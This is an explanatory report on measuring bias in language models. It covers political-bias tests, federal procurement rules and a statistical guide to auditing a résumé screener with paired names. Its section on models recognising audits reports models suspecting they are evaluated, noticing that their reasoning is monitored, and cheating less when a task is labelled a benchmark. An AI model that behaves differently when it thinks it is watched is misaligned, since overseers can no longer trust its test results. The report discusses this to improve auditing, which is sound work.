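OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each answer individually. The test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics: emotionally charged liberal, calmer liberal, neutral, calmer conservative and emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, grades the answers. It penalizes dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a contested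 question, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

This design can detect a problem that Anthropic's even-handedness score would miss. A chatbot that encourages the anger of a liberal and a conservative equally is even-handed, but OpenAI's grader would mark down both replies. But a thorough reply to one side and an adequate reply to the other might each pass OpenAI's grader, and only a comparison would reveal the difference.

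OpenAI's older models had bias scores of 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The sample answers OpenAI's staff wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero either, so 30% may understate the improvement. If those answers scored 0.05, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the bias that a model could realistically lose.

The GPT-5 models were close to objective on calm questions and moderately biased on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. That might reflect a political lean in the models, but it might also come from the questions, which differ in content as well as political slant. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die, and the charged conservative one asks why it doesn't use the military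 to make the border safer.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but the company acknowledges that most people aren't asking about politics. If 1% of replies were political, up to 1% of those could be biased and the overall rate would not exceed 0.01%. The main test leaves out answers that draw on web search, where the choice of sources can also introduce bias.

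In the news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, Edwards (2025) argues that OpenAI's talk of objectivity doesn't match what the company measured. He has a point, because two of the five faults OpenAI measured concern how ChatGPT treats the user's own stance. A model could avoid both faults and still get the facts wrong in one party's favour.

### Scores in 2026

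Newer Claude models score close to the maximum on tests of even-handedness. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), Anthropic announced before the US midterm elections that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had each scored 99% on its even-handedness test. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, could not find how many prompt pairs the test used, how they were graded, or the margin of error. It ran its own test of 36 mirrored pairs, and a grader from outside Anthropic passed Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them.

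A test this small can rule out a large imbalance but can't confirm a rate of 99%, because even a perfect 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. When the site repeated questions, it found stronger signs of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, but it retested only one Claude pair.

Other results from 2026 are less dramatic. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions, and rated Sonnet 5 about the same as earlier models on bias and integrity generally. The company has also begun to test longer conversations about elections, in which Opus 5 gave fewer unsatisfactory replies than Opus 4.8. The 2025 test looked at one reply to one short request, so it could not detect a model that drifts towards the user's politics over a long conversation.

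A model that discusses politics fairly may still be biased when it classifies political text. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave models political questionnaires and had them label news articles. Closed-weight commercial models gave markedly more culturally progressive answers than open-weight ones. Models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content.

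A general tendency to place articles too far to the left would explain all of this, because the models would label neutral articles "left" and far-right ones only "right". A progressive reader would be more likely to make the opposite mistake and think a neutral article conservative. The questionnaire answers are therefore a poor guide to how the models label news, and an employer who wants a model to sort articles would have to test it on that task.

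### What users of both parties see

Both companies used models as graders, but the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked the public. In their study, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and judged their slant, giving 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

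Democrats also found the answers slanted and, unlike Republicans, had no reason to dislike the views expressed. This makes it less likely that the ratings just reflect disagreement with those views. Users also rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, which roughly matches the order in Anthropic's later test, although the model versions and methods were different.

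Westwood and colleagues then added a short request for neutrality to the prompt. People rated the new answers as significantly less left-leaning, with the largest improvement among Republicans, and users were also more satisfied. This is better evidence that a plain impartiality instruction works than most of the hiring and grading experiments provide, possibly because the task is different. Tone, emphasis and caveats can make an answer look slanted, and a model can change all of these when asked. In a hiring decision, the model can only choose yes or no, and the instruction doesn't specify which choice is unbiased.

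The neutral answers were also more ambivalent. That is reasonable for most of the 30 topics, which involve trade-offs between values that facts can't settle. But an ambivalent answer to a factual question would look neutral and be wrong. The experiment measured how slanted people found the answers, and the researchers advise against using perception as the only standard.

### Neutral between what?

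These tests are based on at least three ideas of neutrality. A model could treat mirrored requests equally, which is what Anthropic's main score measures. It could aim for the midpoint between the parties, so that neither side's voters think it leans towards the other. Or it could follow the evidence, even when that reflects badly on one party.

Suppose a state starts requiring identification at polling stations, and every careful study finds that turnout did not change. One user asks for an essay arguing that the law kept people from voting, and another asks for one arguing that it didn't.

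| The model's replies | Equal treatment | Balance between parties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally forceful essays | Passes | Passes | Fails, because the first essay misleads |
| A correction for the first user, an essay for the second | Fails | Fails, because it seems to favour Republicans | Passes |
| "Experts disagree" for both | Passes, unless the grader insists on an essay | Passes | Fails |

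None of the three passes every test. The model could write both essays and add a caveat about the studies to the first, but then only one user would get one. If the studies had found that turnout fell, the other user would get the caveat, and it would seem to favour Democrats.

Each standard has a weakness. Equal treatment works well for requests to argue a case, but Anthropic's grader checks for equally strong evidence in both replies, which an honest model can't always supply. The midpoint between the parties moves whenever a party changes its position, so a model that tracked it would have to change its answers even when the facts hadn't changed. Accuracy is the best standard for factual questions, but somebody has to decide which questions the evidence has settled, and the parties often disagree about that.

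In its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic sensibly asks for factual accuracy on every topic, and for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI's grader similarly penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for one side. The difficulty is in the scoring, because a single average over all topics treats disputes about values the same as disputes about turnout figures.

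In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall points out that without better ways to measure ideological bias, technology executives end up choosing the political direction of their models. He thinks this could be beneficial if competing models offered a range of informed views, but it could also let a few billionaires control what people read. He also worries that a government demand for neutrality could become censorship.

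### What federal contracts require

The US government made that demand on 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

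That last condition concerns the developer's intentions and openness more than the model's answers. An unintended slant, like the one respondents saw in Westwood and colleagues' study, would not violate it, though it might violate the general requirement to be nonpartisan. A deliberate slant might be acceptable if the developer disclosed it.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued the memo in December 2025. It requires every new contract for a language model to address both principles, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The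 memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

Vought's memo sets two levels of disclosure. At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance can also request the system prompts, an account of the training that affects factual accuracy, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. If a vendor breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract.

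The memo doesn't set a passing score or specify which kind of test to use. One vendor could submit a score for even-handedness and another a score for charged questions, and an agency couldn't compare them directly.

Departments have since written the memo into their own procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance to its purchasing staff in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued template contract wording on 20 October and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory. Pentagon components may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

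The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, has softened the wording of its AI contract clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported in August that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the draft, including to the phrase "unbiased AI principles". According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final version mostly drops the phrase, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

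The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again. Vought's memo applies in the meantime, and agencies that use the softer clause must still address ideological neutrality somewhere in the contract.

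The GSA clause also allows the government to run automated tests for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that materially increases the bias of a model's output. A vendor that updates its model or system prompt every few weeks would need to run the same political test before and after each update to know whether it had anything to report.

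## Measuring the bias that remains in a deployed system

Bias is easier to measure in hiring than in politics because the standard is clearer. An applicant's name should not change the decision. Suppose a company receives 40,000 applications a year for office jobs. A language model reads each one and selects about half of the applicants for interviews. Its system prompt includes an instruction to be impartial and disregard race and sex. The company wants to know how large a racial gap remains.

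### Building the pairs

The company first chooses which features to vary, and these need to include more than race and sex. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. A company that checked only race and sex would miss that penalty.

Each extra feature also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company tests ten features that have no effect, each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 40%. The company should therefore choose its main comparison, here between Black and White applicants, before collecting any data. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) did this in an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage. The company can treat the other comparisons as leads to check with new files.

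The company then draws a random sample of recent applications and makes two copies of each, one with a name common among Black Americans and one with a name common among White Americans. It should use dozens of names, because any two names may also differ in the age or social class they suggest. The email address and any reference letter must match the new name. The company should also use many different résumés. Testing 100 résumés with 20 pairs of names each is less informative than testing 2,000 separate résumés, because the model may react to the same quirk each time a résumé is reused.

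### Running the screener as deployed

Everything else should stay as it is in real use, including the model version, system prompt, job advertisement and any text about the company. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites Karvonen and Marks's results with realistic prompts as a warning that a bias estimate is only as informative as the context the tester supplies.

The tester should give the model the two versions in separate requests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models two applications side by side that were identical except for the applicant's race or hobby, the models rated every pair a tie. These ties reveal little about how a model treats an applicant whose rivals have different résumés. The models also favoured the candidate listed first, by as much as any demographic effect in the study. If the deployed system ranks applicants, the tester therefore has to vary their order, as with model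 judges.

The company runs every pair with the impartiality instruction and again without it, so each résumé produces four decisions. Two checks make the results easier to interpret:

- **Pairs that should match.** The company gives a few hundred résumés two different White names. If the decisions still differ in 8% of these pairs, much of the disagreement in the main test has nothing to do with race.
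- **A planted gap.** Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size and confirmed that their estimates tracked them. The company could do a simple version of this by changing some recorded decisions, enough to add 3 points to the gap, and checking that its analysis finds them.

### How many pairs?

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap the company needs to detect. Gao and colleagues tested models released since 2024 and found statistically significant racial gaps of 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, so an audit that can detect only gaps of 10 points or more is of little use. Suppose the company chooses 2 points. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap.

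If it put Black names on one set of applications and White names on a different set, it would need:

files per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,800

A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary when the two interview rates are 51% and 49%.

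Pairs are much more efficient, because most of that variation comes from differences between résumés, and both versions of a pair have the same résumé. Only the pairs that get different decisions add to the gap. If one pair in ten does, the company needs:

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,960

That is 3,920 decisions instead of 19,600. The reduction depends on how consistent the model is, so the company should run a small pilot first. If one pair in four got different decisions, it would need 4,900 pairs. Even if only one pair in ten did, detecting a very small gap of 0.37 points would still take about 57,000 pairs, more than the company's applications for a year.

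### Reading the result

Suppose the company tests 1,960 pairs and gets these results:

| Who gets an interview | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 860 | 882 |
| Only the version with the Black name | 160 | 118 |
| Only the version with the White name | 80 | 78 |
| Neither version | 860 | 882 |
| **Gap in favour of Black names** | **4.1 points** | **2.0 points** |

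The gap is the difference between the two middle rows divided by the number of pairs. With the instruction, it is (118 − 78) ÷ 1,960, or 2.0 points. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(share of pairs with different decisions ÷ number of pairs)

With the instruction, 196 pairs (10%) got different decisions, so the margin of error is 1.4 points and the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. The company can be fairly confident that some bias remains.

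The evidence that the instruction helped is weaker. The gap fell by 2.0 points, but the margin of error on that change is about 2.1 points, because both gaps are uncertain. This assumes that the errors in the two runs are unrelated; using the same résumés in both may reduce the margin somewhat. Reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about twice as many pairs as detecting a 2-point gap. A company that reported only that the instruction halved the bias would be overstating its evidence.

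### No gap found, or a small gap shown

If 98 interviews had gone only to the Black name and 98 only to the White name, the observed gap would be zero, but the 95% interval would still extend 1.4 points either way. A smaller test would give a wider interval. With 100 pairs it would extend about 6 points either way, so a company could truthfully say that it had found no significant difference even if its screener had a 5-point gap.

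To show that a gap is small, the company needs an equivalence test. The company chooses in advance the largest gap it would tolerate, called the equivalence margin, and passes the system only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. In the standard test at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely within the margin. If there is no gap and one pair in ten gets different decisions, the company needs about 2,140 pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 percentage points, and about 8,600 with a margin of 1 point.

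A gap can be statistically significant and still be small enough to pass. With 20,000 pairs and an observed gap of 0.5 points, the 95% interval would run from just above zero to about 0.9 points. The bias would almost certainly be real, but it would be well within a 2-point margin.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* gives a real example of this reasoning. An earlier study of requests for charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier study's. In lending and medical triage, the smallest penalty they could detect was larger than the earlier study's, so those results were inconclusive.

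No statistical formula can supply the margin. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) sets no universal margin because the acceptable tolerance depends on the application. At an interview rate of about 50%, a 2-point gap means one group gets interviews 96% as often as the other. If the company interviewed only 5% of applicants, the same gap could mean rates of 6% and 4%, so one group would get interviews only two-thirds as often, which would fall short of the US government's four-fifths rule of thumb for selection rates.

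### Gaps that cancel out

An average of zero can also hide large gaps in opposite directions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in job advertisements led models to favour non-White candidates, while coded exclusionary language about cultural fit led them to favour White ones. If half of the company's advertisements produce a 3-point gap in one direction and half in the other, the overall gap is zero even though the applicants for every job face a bias.

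The company should therefore report the gap separately for each kind of advertisement, job and location that might matter. This makes each estimate less precise. Splitting 1,960 pairs equally between two kinds of advertisement raises the margin of error for each from 1.4 to 2 points, but the company would still detect gaps of plus and minus 3 points most of the time.

Opposite effects can also cancel out within one kind of job, because names might help some applicants and hurt others in ways that a breakdown by advertisement would not show. The pairs with two White names provide a baseline for detecting this. If decisions differ in 10% of the Black–White pairs and 10% of the White–White pairs, the model is simply inconsistent. If they differ in 10% of the Black–White pairs but only 3% of the White–White pairs, race is changing individual decisions even when the average gap is zero.

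### Decisions, associations and representations

A tester can measure more than a model's decisions. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of a fair model: its output stays about the same when a person's group changes, and it does not guess a person's group from a stereotyped word such as "doctor" or "nurse". A résumé screener could have either property without the other.

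| What the tester measures | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on counterfactual pairs | Whether a feature changes the outcome in the tested setting | Bias in other settings |
| Word associations | Stereotypes that the model denies when asked directly | Whether they affect any decision |
| Internal representations | Differences between groups that do not appear in the output | Whether those differences are large enough to matter |
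| Agents' choices | Bias in the small steps of a longer task | How common the bias is |

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai et al., 2025) reports the finding in its title, based on word-association tasks. These tasks are easy to run, but they can't replace tests of a model's decisions, because its associations may not affect its choices.

**Internal representations.** Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for internal representations of a person's expertise in three small open models. As Karvonen and Marks did for race, they found a direction in the activations, which in this case separates sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" from sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They score expertise by how far an activation lies along this direction.

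They then added details such as "I'm a woman" to work-related questions. The expertise scores varied between demographic groups, but the reading level of the answers mostly did not vary by race or sex. Income affected both measures. The differences did not always match familiar stereotypes, since Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to people who said they were Black, Hispanic or on a low income. Averages also hid differences within single occupations. The paper is not entirely consistent about how strong the evidence is. The caption of its main chart reports no significant differences by gender or race, though it may be referring only to reading levels.

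In a hiring task with 111 résumés, pushing the activations of Gemma 2 2B towards expertise raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. So the direction can affect decisions. The scores differed between groups, but Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences in hiring rates, and they conclude that tests of behaviour underestimate bias. However, with 111 pairs, one in ten of which got different decisions, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the models may have had a modest hiring bias that the test was too small to detect.

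**Agents' choices.** An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps, such as reading an application, asking for missing documents and booking an interview. It can treat people unequally before it makes any formal decision, so *AgentFairBench* also tracks agents' requests for information.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li et al., 2026) looked for bias in everyday choices. GPT-5.4 played 20 personas from each group and chose between two reasonable actions in scenarios based on a US government survey of how people spend their time. The paper collects 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. For example, 25% of the very conservative personas completed the census online, while every persona from the other political groups did. In 48.6% of the cases, all 20 personas from at least one group made the same choice.

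These cases show that such differences can arise in many ordinary situations, but not how often they do, because Alexander and colleagues were looking for them. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a demographic feature, and when a scenario showed no significant difference, they could replace it up to three times. If there were no real differences, four attempts at the 5% level would still produce a false positive for up to 19% of the combinations, or about 150. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain all 506.

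Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max reproduced the order of the groups' choices in more than 92% of the 306 cases that the researchers reran. However, both models were given the same persona descriptions. If GPT-5.4 had written stereotypes into those descriptions, the other models could have reproduced the pattern simply by following them. An employer using an agent would learn more by changing the name on one real application and comparing every step the agent takes for both versions.

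Human reviewers can't replace these measurements. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved a review, and some dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed. In one case, female personas set off an outdoor siren more often than male ones when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits".

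### Does a hidden association count as bias?

Suppose a screener internally scores Black applicants as less expert, but its decisions never differ by race. Fuentes and Mueller would call this bias, because they define bias as an irrelevant attribute influencing the model's internal assessment of a person. Their best argument is that further training or an unusual prompt can bring back behaviour that developers have trained out of a model. A currently harmless association might begin to affect decisions when the company changes its job advertisement or raises its hiring standard.

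On the other hand, there may be good reasons for a model to represent race. Understanding a complaint about discrimination, for example, requires information about which names are common in which groups. And even if pushing the activations far along a direction changes decisions, the much smaller natural differences between applicants may not. Fairness to applicants also depends on what happens to them, so a rejected applicant has little reason to care about an association that didn't affect the decision.

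Residual bias is a gap in decisions, so a hidden association that never affects a decision doesn't count. But an audit covers only some applications and contexts, so it can't rule out an effect in the others. A hidden association is therefore best treated as a warning about where to test next. If the internal scores differ most for warehouse managers, the company should run more pairs for that job. Only open models allow this use of internal scores.

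### When the model recognises the audit

A model may behave differently from usual when its prompts look like a test, and this can distort an audit. The audit will understate the bias if the model treats both names equally only because the prompts look like a discrimination test, and may overstate it if the model overcorrects. Using paired prompts does not solve this problem, because the resemblance to a test can change the gap between the names.

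Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents findings from the institute's pre-release tests of models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Neither result comes from a hiring test, but the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit also recognised transparent tests of discrimination nearly every time.

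Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This suggests that a model in a résumé audit may be affected less by a general suspicion that it is being tested than by a clue to the test's purpose, such as two nearly identical résumés with stereotypically Black and White names.

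The effect also varies between models. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, which come from a single task, very tentative. Developers don't always measure the effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's interpretability tools linked a choice by Mythos 5.2 to awareness of a test in 43% of audit transcripts, but that the company gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

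Realistic files are the most practical remedy. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, through a new model before release. The files should also be recent. In a related test, OpenAI cautions that older public conversations may not reveal the same failures as current private ones, because people now use AI differently.

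The company can also test the model within its live system. When a real application arrives, software sends the model a copy with a different name, in a separate request at another time, and records the decision without acting on it. The model then sees one ordinary application at a time. To check whether the model can recognize the copies, the company could show it a separate set of original and altered files and ask which are tests. If it picks out altered files no more often than originals, the alterations probably don't reveal the audit.

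### What to write in the prompt

General appeals to be fair have a poor record. Cotta and Maddison (2025), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, argue that such appeals rely on the model's own understanding of bias. They developed a prompting strategy based on an explicit definition of which differences must not affect the answer, and it reduced bias consistently where general instructions did not. The company's prompt should likewise state what counts, what doesn't, and how to decide. It might read:

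> Check the application against each requirement in the list of five below, and cite the line of the résumé that meets it. A name, or any other detail that only suggests the applicant's race, sex, age or disability, must not raise or lower your assessment. Do not disfavour any group, or favour one to make up for past disadvantage. Before you answer, check that you would make the same decision if the same record had a different name on it.

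The prompt's final sentence adapts the consider-the-opposite method, which has worked on people but may not work on this model. The warning against favouring a group has had mixed results in hiring tests. The company should therefore test the prompt, and could drop any sentence that does not reduce the gap. It should also leave out text irrelevant to the decision, such as a page about the company's culture.

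### What to enforce, and when to test again

The company should enforce rules in software rather than in the prompt wherever it can. Software can remove names, photographs and addresses before the model reads an application, put applicants in random order and apply the same cut-off to everyone. The company should also count refusals, since a model may decline to assess applications without names. If the company runs an open model, it can also consider editing the model's internals.

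If software removes the names, the audit should vary the remaining clues, such as colleges, clubs and career breaks, instead of names. If recruiters see the names later, the company should record the model's decisions separately from the recruiters' decisions.

The company should repeat the audit after any change to the model, the prompt, the advertisements or the cut-off, even a change that seems merely technical. El Kady and colleagues tested three open models on questions about social stereotypes after 4-bit quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On the text questions, two models' bias scores got worse. The third's improved, but its accuracy fell by 7 points. In one model, the loss of accuracy was concentrated in questions that did not contain enough information to answer, where a model can most easily rely on a stereotype instead.

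The repeat audits shouldn't be much smaller than the original. When El Kady and colleagues cut the text test to about an eighth of its size, the choice of questions to keep affected the bias scores two to six times as much as it did when they cut the test in half.

Developers can also change a hosted model without the customer noticing, so the company should keep testing between known changes. If it sends altered copies of 5% of its applications through the live system, it will collect 2,000 pairs a year, enough for a margin of error of about 1.4 points. After one quarter it will have only 500 pairs and a margin of about 2.8 points, so a quarterly check can catch a sudden large gap but not a small one. Even if the screener is unbiased, four checks a year at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm in about one year in five. The company should decide in advance how it will respond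 to an alarm. For example, it could run a full audit with fresh files within a month and have recruiters review every rejection in the meantime.
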